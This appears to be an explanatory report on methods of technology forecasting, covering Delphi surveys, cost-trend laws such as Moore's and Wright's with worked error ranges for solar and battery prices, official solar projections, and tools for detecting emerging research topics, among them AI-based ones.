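Britain used a Delphi survey in its Technology Foresight Programme, which it launched in 1994 after a 1993 government white paper. Fifteen panels each wrote a report, and many thousands of people took part, according to *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a summary by POST, Parliament's science office.

The Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, welcomed the openness of the survey but thought the programme had moved too fast. Tight timetables and too few support staff had put panels under pressure to write conclusions before they had fully analysed the data. The boundaries between the 15 panels also seemed arbitrary. Such boundaries can distort a survey, because a topic that falls between two panels may never reach the questionnaire.

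The UK programme's second round had no Delphi survey and put more effort into building a "forward thinking culture", according to ITAS's *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003). Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, later assessed the original experts' estimates, but by then the programme had long since dropped the kind of survey in which the lessons could have been applied. Repeating the survey, as Japan does, is valuable partly because each new panel can see how earlier ones did.

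### Faults in the answers and how to reduce them

Experts tend to be optimistic about their own fields. In *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight*, Günther Tichy (2004) examined an Austrian Delphi survey and found that people who rated their own expertise highest were also the most optimistic. The bias was stronger among those in business than in universities or government. Specialists know the most about what a technology can do, but they may think less about the factories, regulations and customers it will need.

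Many respondents also stand to benefit from the results. 未来工学研究所's *科学技術の将来見通しに関するアンケート調査* (2023) reports that 67.3% of respondents to the eleventh survey were academics and about 87% were active in research and development. A battery researcher who rates batteries as important and nearly ready may be sincere, but the answer helps the case for battery funding. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove most of the people who understand the subject.

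A better remedy is to record each respondent's expertise and employer, then publish each group's answers separately. For the solar panels, the organisers could ask materials scientists when a durable cell will exist, and ask installers and insurers when they would accept a 25-year warranty. If the scientists answer 2032 and the insurers answer 2042, the gap suggests that testing durability may be a bigger obstacle than making the cell, which an average of 2037 would hide.

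Pressure to agree is harder to remove. In the British government's *Drivers of technological needs project*, participants could know who else was taking part but not what any of them had answered. Even when answers are anonymous, everyone can see where the majority stands. Organisers can show the full spread of answers, with the arguments for the most extreme ones, and keep the first-round answers. NISTEP analysed the first-round answers in its tenth survey to find unusual ideas before the experts converged.

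A topic can also be too specific. For years, the Japanese surveys asked about large solar cells with an efficiency above 20% made from amorphous silicon, a form without a regular crystal structure. No one had achieved this by 2009, and in the ninth survey NISTEP asked about cheap thin-film cells without naming the material. The broader question is more useful to someone who wants cheap electricity, but someone funding work on amorphous silicon needs the specific one. Asking both questions would show whether experts doubt the goal or only one way of reaching it.

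However carefully its questions are worded, a survey can miss a technology because nobody put it on the list of topics. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the Japanese surveys for topics that mention artificial intelligence. They found 13 in 1987, 14 in 1992, one in 2005 and none in 2010, then 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. The search would have missed topics that described the same work in other words, such as speech recognition. Even so, AI was missing from the list two years before a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012 and helped to start the current boom.

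岸本 and 富澤 attribute the pattern to earlier booms in AI, and the delay to panels choosing topics a few years before publication. The number of topics on a subject is therefore a poor sign of how promising it is. One remedy would be to reserve some places for once-popular subjects that have dropped off the list, and to ask what would have to change for them to succeed.

### Whether a second round improves the forecast

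Experiments give the Delphi method some support. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate individuals' answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. But many of the experiments used students and questions with known answers, such as facts from an almanac. On such questions, people can often tell when they don't know the answer, and then move towards those who do. This may work less well for forecasts 20 years ahead, because even the most confident person may know very little.

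The Japanese surveys show how much answers change in the second round, but not whether they become more accurate. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the expected date moved two or three years later for about 20% of topics, and the spread of answers narrowed to about five years for roughly half. The later dates would be more accurate if the first answers were too optimistic, but most topics in that survey, held in 2014, have not yet reached their expected dates.

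People who drop out can also make opinions appear to change. In 2014, 4,309 experts answered the first round and only 1,933 the second. If those with unusual views were more likely to leave, the answers would converge even if nobody had changed their mind. To separate dropout from real changes of opinion, organisers should compare both rounds using only the people who answered twice. Once the forecast dates arrive, they can check how accurate each round's median was. If the second round's was no more accurate, a single round with more experts may be a better use of the money.

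### Language models as panel members

A planner can now ask a language model to answer a Delphi questionnaire many times, once as a chemist, once as a regulator and so on. This costs little, but the answers are not independent. They all depend on the same training and may share the same mistakes, so close agreement between them is weak evidence. Using several models helps only partly, because developers train them on much of the same text.

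Old surveys are a poor test of such panels. A model asked to forecast livestock cloning as if it were 1996 has been trained on text about Dolly the sheep. A fair test would use events that happen after the model is trained. For instance, a planner could save a model's answers to the twelfth survey now and, as the forecast dates pass, check whether they or the human medians were more accurate.

Models may be more useful before the survey begins. A planner could give several of them a short description of the world at an imaginary date and ask whether each of the 836 topics had come true by then. If their answers about a topic differ, its wording may be ambiguous, and the panel can fix it before thousands of experts answer.

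## Extrapolating measured trends in cost and performance

If a technology has many years of cost or performance data, planners can extrapolate the trend instead of asking experts for a date. Anyone using the same data and formula will get the same forecast. Researchers can also test the formula on old data to measure its typical error, which the reviews of Japan's surveys never did for the experts' dates.

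### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, which means growth of about 41% a year. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any cost or performance figure that changes by a steady percentage over time. For cost, the formula is:

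cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(*μt*)

Here *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling. With a *μ* of −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves in roughly seven years.

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit and *w* sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), so a *w* of 0.32 gives a 20% fall per doubling. Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 batteries and the latest one costs $100. After five doublings they will have made 32,000, and a battery will cost about $33 ($100 × 0.8⁵). The first doubling takes 1,000 more batteries, but the fifth takes 16,000. A young technology can therefore get cheaper quickly, while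 one that already sells in huge numbers may need many years to double its cumulative production.

The two laws suggest different policies. If Moore's law is right, a government that wants cheap batteries can wait, but if Wright's law is right, buying more batteries will make them cheaper sooner. It is seldom possible to tell from the data which is right. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out that the laws give the same forecasts whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. For example, if it grows by 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, and a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fall of about 8% a year. Falling prices could also cause production to grow, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. A good fit to Wright's law is therefore weak evidence that a subsidy will cut costs.

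### Testing the laws on old data

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from only the data available at a past date and comparing them with what happened. It used records spanning 10 to 39 years for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory, solar panels and beer.

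| Law | What it uses to predict cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse for distant years |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse for the next few years |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse for distant years |
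| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

The two formulas that added another variable to Wright's law fitted past data well but forecast badly. Extra variables can make a formula fit chance variations in the data that won't recur.

Wright's law was slightly more accurate than Moore's law, but this advantage is less useful in practice because the test used actual production to predict cost. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which adds another source of error. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law did only slightly better. Forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them would remove little of the error.

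Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A planner should therefore spend more time checking the data for the technology in question than deciding which law to use.

### How large the error is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a Moore's law forecast is likely to be. They assume that the logarithm of the cost moves by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If a shortage pushes up the price this year, the next forecast starts from the higher price, instead of assuming that the price will return to its old path. The formula is:

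expected squared error = *K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The error is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs. *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The *τ* inside the last bracket represents future shocks, which past data cannot remove. The *τ*²/*m* term represents the risk that the estimated trend is wrong. For a forecast 20 years ahead from five yearly changes, the second term is 80 and the first is 20, so most of the error comes from the short record. With 33 yearly changes, the second term falls to about 12. The fraction corrects for *K* also being an estimate. It equals 2 when *m* is 5 and is close to 1 for long records.

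Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so deviations from the trend cancel out less than they would if they were independent. They added a term, *θ*, for this effect, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well.

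They then forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013, with a *μ* of −0.10, a *K* of 0.15 and an *m* of 33. The calculation for 2030, 17 years ahead, goes as follows:

1. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15.
2. The last bracket is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8.
3. The correction for related shocks raises this to 47.4. The fraction is so close to 1 that Farmer and Lafond leave it out.
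4. The typical error is 0.15 × √47.4, or 1.03.
5. Since this is an error in logarithms, the planner multiplies and divides the central forecast by e^1.03, or 2.8. This gives a range of $0.05 to $0.42, with about a two-in-three chance of containing the price.

| Year | Central forecast | Two-in-three range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.23 to $0.73 | $0.13 to $1.27 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.11 to $0.56 | $0.05 to $1.23 |
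| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

These prices are in 2013 dollars. The ranges are wide, but funders can still use them to estimate the chance that solar will become cheaper than a competitor. If a competitor cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and never got cheaper, solar would have about a 72% chance of undercutting it by 2030 on these figures. The central forecast alone would suggest that solar was certain to win.

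By 2025 Chinese factories were selling ordinary modules for roughly $0.10 per watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That is below the two-in-three range for 2025 but inside the 95% range. Many of the factories were losing money at that price, so some of the fall came from a glut rather than cheaper production. Modules are also only part of the cost of a solar plant. Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power* reports that the cost of solar projects with fixed panels rose in 2025.

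The method's error ranges are probably somewhat too narrow for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power and crude oil. The ranges therefore describe only technologies known to have improved over their whole record, and a planner with six years of data on a new technology doesn't yet know whether it belongs in that group.

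### Experts against formulas

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared expert and formula-based forecasts for six energy technologies. In earlier studies, specialists had estimated the technologies' future costs, giving a range for each estimate. Meng, Way and colleagues made forecasts from the same period using Moore's and Wright's laws, and compared both sets with the costs in 2019.

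The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector. If so, the six results share a cause and are closer to a single test than to six independent ones. The forecasts also covered no more than ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that formulas are always better.

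Experts were too pessimistic about wind as well. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) found that by 2020 experts expected wind power in 2050 to cost half as much as experts had predicted in 2015. In the Austrian survey, by contrast, specialists were too optimistic about their own fields. Fear of embarrassment may explain the pessimism about wind. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz in 2021 that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that much. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs, on the other hand, were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Past cost trends would have been a useful warning for both wind and nuclear power.

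When a technology has hardly any record, formulas don't help, but researchers can ask experts about something easier to judge than cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts rate how complex a design is and how much each buyer needs it customised. The researchers then look up how fast costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. Researchers can also estimate the rate of improvement from patents, as in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*.

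A planner who knows the learning rate still has to decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* shows that this choice can change forecasts a great deal for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Suppose the world has built 16 gigawatts (GW) of electrolysers, of which 1 GW uses a new design, then builds another 16 GW, all using the new design. If every manufacturer learns from every other, total production has doubled once, and a 20% fall per doubling makes the new design 20% cheaper. If only experience with the new design counts, its total production has doubled about four times, and its cost falls by 60%.

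### Official solar forecasts that stayed flat

The best-known failure to follow a trend is in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) scenarios for how much solar power countries will install each year. The IEA, which advises governments, publishes these scenarios in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares one series of the scenarios with actual installations. Each new edition started from the latest, higher figure and then assumed that yearly installations would stay about the same. When installations are growing by 25% a year, a flat forecast is too low by a factor of three after five years.

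Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, researchers at LUT University in Finland, checked every edition of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022. They write in pv magazine that the IEA was mostly accurate about total energy demand but largely underestimated solar. Even in its 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, yearly solar installations would peak at 657 GW in 2040, whereas the world already installed 593 GW in 2024.

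The IEA usually defends its scenarios by saying that they show what would follow from certain policies and are not forecasts. This is a fair defence of any single edition, since the agency is not to blame for policies that governments adopted later. It is less convincing when the same error recurs for many years, and people who plan power grids need a forecast whatever the IEA calls its scenarios. Commercial forecasters had the same problem. In 2019 BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expected 124 to 157 GW of new solar in 2021, but by 2021 it had raised this to 160 to 209 GW, according to PV Tech.

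Underestimated growth and overestimated costs can reinforce each other. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many cost figures in energy models are still too pessimistic, particularly for solar panels and batteries. If a model assumes that panels are expensive, it will project fewer installations, and under Wright's law fewer installations lead to a slower projected fall in cost.

The next flat forecast for solar could be right, even though earlier ones were wrong. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of new solar capacity for 2025 to 2030 to about 3,600 GW, with nearly 600 GW in 2025 and a slight slowdown from 2026 to 2028, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports. One scenario in that year's *World Energy Outlook* has about 540 GW a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.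 Lopez and colleagues, who favour an energy system run entirely on renewables, expect installations to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030. Every S-curve flattens eventually, and the past record can't show whether solar has reached that point.

Forecasts with probabilities would make this easier to judge. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues found in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* that wind and solar power tend to grow steadily in a country for long periods, interrupted by bursts. They built a model that gives the odds of different outcomes. When they gave it only data up to 2015, it correctly predicted what followed, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew what had happened after 2015 when they designed the model, so a forecast for 2035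 will be a harder test.

### Battery prices in 2026

Battery prices can rise in a single year despite a long downward trend. McKerracher, who leads BloombergNEF's transport research, gives average pack prices of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of about 16% a year. BloombergNEF expected a further 3% fall to $105 in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). Instead, the price rose by 5% to $117, according to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. It was only the second yearly rise since 2010, after one in 2022.

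BloombergNEF's new survey gives the 2025 price as $111, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). The 5% rise is measured from that figure. Measured from the earlier figure of $108, the rise would be 8%. BloombergNEF probably revised the 2025 price to adjust for inflation. Planners should take the whole series from the latest edition of the survey, or they may mistake inflation for a change in the technology.

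If the old trend had continued, the 2026 price would have been about $93. The actual price was 26% higher. If battery prices vary as much from year to year as solar module prices do, that gap is about one and a half times a typical yearly shock, which is unusual but far from proof that the trend has broken. Adding 2026 to the record lowers the estimated yearly fall only from 16% to about 15%. The starting point for new forecasts changes more, from $111 to $117.

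The average also hides large differences.

| Market | Price per kilowatt-hour in 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | $145 | Up 16% |
| Europe | $130 | Down 4% |
| China | $88 | Up 2% |
| Electric vehicles, worldwide | $104 | Up 2% |
| Stationary storage, worldwide | $89 | Up 23% |

Kothari attributes the rise in North America to tariffs and more local production, and the pressure on storage batteries to soaring demand. Raw material prices may also have contributed, as the IEA reports that the price of lithium more than doubled between the start of 2025 and the start of 2026. These causes have little to do with how well manufacturers can make batteries. BloombergNEF still expects prices to fall over the next five to ten years, but more gradually than before.

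### What a trend leaves out

Extrapolation needs a quantity that means the same thing throughout the record, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Televisions, by contrast, have improved so much since 1960 that a planner who follows only their price will underestimate the progress. Some important goals have no agreed measure. For example, there is no long series of numbers for how well a home-care robot treats a frightened patient.

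Some costs do not fall. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without any lasting trend, and the cost of American nuclear power rose two- or threefold over several decades. Trends can also run into limits, as the efficiency of silicon solar cells is doing, and raw material prices may set a floor for costs.

A cost trend also doesn't show what people will use a technology for. Falling battery prices made both electric cars and grid storage more attractive, but a planner couldn't tell from the trend which would grow faster. In 2026 several American manufacturers, including General Motors and Tesla, cut their output of car batteries and switched to storage, where demand was stronger. A planner who had forecast the price correctly could still have funded research on the wrong kind of battery.

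The timing of individual advances is harder to predict than the long-run rate. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) studied 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. It looked for years in which the best products on one measure, such as memory speed, improved by more than about 26%. In the 29 capabilities it examined most closely, 78% of these advances ended within a single year. A smooth Moore's law curve can therefore be an average of long pauses and sudden jumps.

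M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict advances in a larger group of 204 capabilities. One model used four facts about each capability's history, such as its recent improvement and the time since its last advance. The other added 20 indicators of the product market, including the number of products and the competition between manufacturers. Each model made 2,393 predictions for 2005 to 2023, using only earlier data.

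The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. The researchers scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to a case with an advance than to one without, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The larger model, which included the extra indicators, scored 0.042 lower on average and did worse in 15 of the 19 years. It was also overconfident, as advances followed only 11% of the time when it gave probabilities of 20% to 30%. It had 24 variables and, for the earliest forecasts, as few as 55 past cases to learn from, so it probably picked up coincidental patterns.

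The simpler model predicted poorly too. Advances occurred in about 11% of all cases, and giving every case an 11% chance would have produced a slightly smaller average squared error than either model, though nobody could have known the exact figure in advance. The catalogues also lack sales and prices, which might have predicted advances better than the number of products did. For now, planners have little reason to pay for market data to predict when the next advance will come.

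### When the forecast became a plan

Moore's law lasted so long partly because the chip industry organised itself around it. To shrink its transistors, a chipmaker needs new printing machines, chemicals and design software from other companies, and these take years to develop. If one supplier is late, the others have spent their money too early.

In the early 1990s the American Semiconductor Industry Association began to publish a roadmap to solve this problem, and industry groups from Europe and Asia joined later in the decade. The roadmap's tables listed the transistor sizes and other properties that chips would need in each of the next 15 years or so. Colours showed whether engineers already knew how to manufacture chips that met each requirement, and red meant that nobody did. Companies and universities could then work on the red entries, knowing roughly when the industry would need an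 answer.

The roadmap was both a forecast and a plan. Chipmakers expected their competitors to meet its dates, so they tried to meet them first, and in the late 1990s the industry moved faster than the roadmap had scheduled. RethinkX, a think tank that studies technological disruption, calls this explanation compelling but asks how such a self-reinforcing process starts and whether it applies to solar panels and batteries. Those industries had no equally detailed shared timetable, yet their costs also fell for decades, so a steady trend doesn't require a roadmap.

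Even so, planners shouldn't expect another field to match the pace of chips without similar money and coordination. The timetable also didn't remove physical and financial limits. In 2015 Intel said its cycle had lengthened from two years to about two and a half, and the last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016. The roadmap's red entries may be its most useful feature for research funders, because they turned a general trend into a list of specific problems with dates.

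Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing power used to train the largest AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. The performance per dollar of AI chips improved by only about 30% a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. Extrapolating this trend therefore requires forecasting how much companies will spend as well as how much chips will improve.

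The testing organisation METR measures AI capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it reported that the best models could complete software tasks of roughly an hour with a 50% success rate, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Three more doublings at that rate would bring it to eight hours by December 2026. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least kept up with the trend. But a hospital or a bank would need the trend for a success rate much higher than 50%.

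## Finding rising research topics in papers, patents and grants

A new research topic rarely has a record of costs or performance to extrapolate, but researchers write papers about it, win grants and file patents. Analysts use these documents to find emerging topics, which are still small but are growing, or about to grow, unusually fast. They sort the documents by topic, count them year by year, and predict which topics will grow.

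### Defining and counting topics

The simplest way to define a topic is by words. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences and merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language models". But the same word can mean different things. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes software that matched "SOF" to sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug that dates from 2010. Reproductive biologists had used the same letters since the 1970s for a fluid in which they grow embryos, so some papers that seemed to be about the drug were decades older than it. Planners can catch such mistakes by reading the oldest papers on a supposedly new topic.

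Researchers can also define topics by citations. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, sorted 43 million documents into about 105,000 clusters, mostly by which papers cite one another. This can group work on the same problem even when researchers use different names for it. The method is harder to test fairly on old data, because clusters built today are based partly on citations made after the forecast date.

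Librarians and patent offices also assign documents to standard categories, which are consistent but slow to change. Gracia dates the rise of spatial transcriptomics, a way of mapping gene activity within a tissue, to December 2018, but the main index of biomedical papers added a heading for it only in January 2026. Indexes can attach new headings to old papers, which makes a topic look older than it is.

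Patent data have a further delay. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs*, found that the number of granted US patents drops sharply for applications filed from 2019 onwards, mainly because the patent office had not finished processing the later applications. A planner could easily mistake the drop for a loss of interest.

Raw counts exaggerate a topic's growth when the whole field is expanding. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, papers on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. But the total number of papers at the five conferences rose from 2,445 to 19,800, so the topic's share grew only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Using shares corrects for the field's growth, but growth rates are still unreliable when a topic has very few papers. A topic that goes from five papers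 to seven in three years has grown by about 12% a year, perhaps because one laboratory hired another student.

### Five attributes of an emerging technology

Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies and combined their definitions into five attributes.

| Attribute | Meaning | Possible early evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | It works on a different principle from its predecessors, or serves a new purpose | Specialists' reviews and editorials |
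| Relatively fast growth | It grows faster than other technologies in its field | Funding data |
| Coherence | Researchers form a lasting community with shared terms | Fewer competing names, dedicated conference sessions |
| Prominent impact | It could change a field or the wider economy | Published expectations, which may be hype |
| Uncertainty and ambiguity | Its uses and results are still open | Conflicting visions of its future |

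Rotolo and colleagues found that counting papers and patents works much better in retrospect than while a technology is emerging, because its growth does not yet show in the literature. Most studies in their review measured novelty or growth and simply assumed impact.

Written expectations appear earlier, but people who want funding have a reason to exaggerate them. For example, governments had to believe nanotechnology was a single field before they would fund it as one, although critics saw it as a miscellaneous collection of materials research. Counting papers mostly measures growth, so planners still have to judge a topic's other attributes themselves.

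### FUSE and the critical success index

The US intelligence agencies wanted two to five years' warning of new technologies, so their research agency, IARPA (2011), announced FUSE, a programme to search the world's papers and patents automatically. According to its web page, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, the programme covered English and Chinese texts and started from the hypothesis that emerging technologies leave traces in the public literature. It ran until 2017.

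Klavans and colleagues, one of whom had been the programme's founding manager, write that the main difficulty was deciding how to measure success. After consulting potential users, the programme settled on two conditions for a useful list of technical terms. At least a third of the terms on the list had to become prominent, and the list had to include at least half of all the terms that did. Together these give a minimum score on the critical success index, which weather forecasters use for rare events:

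critical success index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 100 topics are going to grow exceptionally, and an analyst lists 150 topics, 50 of which are among those 100. That makes 50 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses, so the index is 50/(50 + 100 + 50), or 25%, which was the FUSE threshold. Three-day forecasts of extreme weather usually score slightly less. The index ignores topics that the analyst rightly left off the list, so nobody can score well by predicting that no topic will grow exceptionally.

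Klavans and colleagues applied this threshold to their clusters, calling growth exceptional if a cluster's share of all papers rose by more than 8% a year from its latest peak to three years after the forecast. They predicted exceptional growth from how recently the cluster had peaked, how new its papers were, whether its researchers had started to cite newer work, and how many of its papers were in leading journals.

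Their 2014 forecasts passed the threshold in six of nine fields with both an older and a newer set of clusters, but not in the same six fields. Basic physics passed only with the older set, where it had just ten fast-growing clusters and would have failed with one fewer hit. Computing passed both times. In the older set, 43% of the listed computing clusters grew exceptionally, compared with about 5% of all computing clusters. Sustainability failed both times, as did a field that includes law, politics and economics. This method would therefore help a funder of climate policy research less than a funder of biochemistry.

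These results cover only clusters with at least 20 papers in the forecast year. When Klavans and colleagues included smaller clusters, neither set reached 25% in any year. The method can help identify which small but established topics will grow, but it is unreliable for the newest topics, where early warning would be most valuable.

They also published ten forecasts from 2018, including ones for generative adversarial networks (an early method for producing realistic images) and hate speech detection. They said they would score the forecasts once they had data for 2021, but Gracia looked for the scores in 2026 and didn't find any. CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that funded the study, has used such forecasts to identify active areas of AI research.

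### Recent forecasts for AI and quantum computing

Khanbayov and Kurban tested a simpler rule on AI topics. It flags a topic that first appeared within the past three years, grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the past two years, has appeared at no fewer than three of the five conferences, and has between 5 and 300 papers a year. They applied the rule to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which had at least tripled their yearly paper count by 2025.

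Thirty topics tripled, a base rate of 13.5%. The rule flagged 71 topics, of which 19 (27%) tripled. Those 19 were 63% of all the topics that tripled. The rule's critical success index was 23% (19 / (19 + 52 + 11)), slightly below the FUSE threshold.

The test was easier than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the criteria after studying five famous cases, including large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting (a way of building 3D scenes from photographs), which both took off after that year. The conferences also published more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of papers on a topic could triple even if its share of all papers rose by only about a third.

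For 2026 to 2028, the rule flags 126 topics, including AI reasoning, agents and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that papers on reasoning could rise from 216 in 2025 to at least 500 a year by 2027. If the rule is as accurate as before, about 34 of the 126 topics will triple.

Other researchers try to predict which ideas scientists will combine. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), Krenn and colleagues tested programs on a growing network of AI concepts. The best programs scored above 0.99 at predicting new links that would form at least three times. Krenn and colleagues used the same ranking measure as M'Hamdi and Jeong did for electronic components, on which guessing would get 0.5.

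A method with such a score can still produce many false leads. If 100 out of a million possible pairs will become linked, a score of 0.99 means that about 10,000 false pairs rank above each true one on average, so most of the pairs near the top could be wrong. Gu and Krenn's *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) tries the harder task of predicting which new pairs will be highly cited, and reports a score of 0.948 on data from 2019. Citations are probably a better guide to importance than paper counts, but they also measure attention.

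A model's high score is less impressive if a very simple forecast scores almost as well. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (Yousef, Ye and Cheng, 2026) tried to predict how inventors would reuse 201,710 new pairings of patent categories. Its model scored 0.914 using seven facts available in a pairing's first year. A forecast using only the year scored 0.874, so the other six facts added little.

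In quantum computing, the spread of ideas into other work was much easier to predict than their growth within their own topic. Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Conceptual Diffusion in Science*, followed pairs of concepts for five years. Their model explained up to 78% of the variation in how far a pair spread into work on other concepts, and pairs that drew on a wider mixture of earlier ideas spread further. But after they adjusted for the overall growth of science, they could predict little about growth within the pair's own topic. For neural implants, growth within a topic was highly predictable. The main test split the data at random instead of by date, so the model could learn from later years than some of those it was predicting.

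Language models can also suggest what researchers will study next, but vague suggestions are hard to score. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave several models a field's papers up to a certain date and compared the models' ideas with later papers. Qwen2.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1, but it also made broader forecasts. A forecast of "more reliable reasoning", for example, would almost certainly match some later paper. Li and colleagues could not tell how much of Qwen2.5's advantage came from the breadth of its forecasts.

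### Judging a list by rules written in advance

Gracia found no company or public programme that publishes a verdict on its own past lists of emerging topics. NISTEP's reviews of old Delphi surveys come close, but those judge experts' forecasts. Gracia therefore proposes a protocol that fixes four things before anyone can know the outcome:

1. A dated list of candidates. The tool chooses from these using only information from before that date.
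2. The length of its final list. Gracia uses 20 topics a year, so that nobody can keep adding topics until one succeeds.
3. The rule for the verdict.
4. A comparison with topics drawn at random from the same candidates.

Under Gracia's rule, a topic succeeds if its yearly number of papers triples within three years and reaches 100. It fails if the number falls by at least 30%, and any other result counts as neither. The starting point is the last full year before the list, so for a list from June 2022, Gracia compares 2025 with 2021. A topic with 40 papers in 2021 would need 120 in 2025, while one with 10 would need 100. Of the biomedical topics Gracia tracked, 1.4% succeeded and 9.4% failed.

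Gracia applied the protocol to a detector owned by Loxyn, a French company in which Gracia has a financial interest. The six yearly lists from 2017 to 2022 had 120 places in total.

| How the 120 places are filled | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| With the largest topics | 0 | 5 |
| With the topics that grew fastest recently | 22 | 47 |
| By burst detection, a published method for spotting sudden increases | 45 | 10 |
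| At random from the detector's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| By the detector | 85 | 3 |

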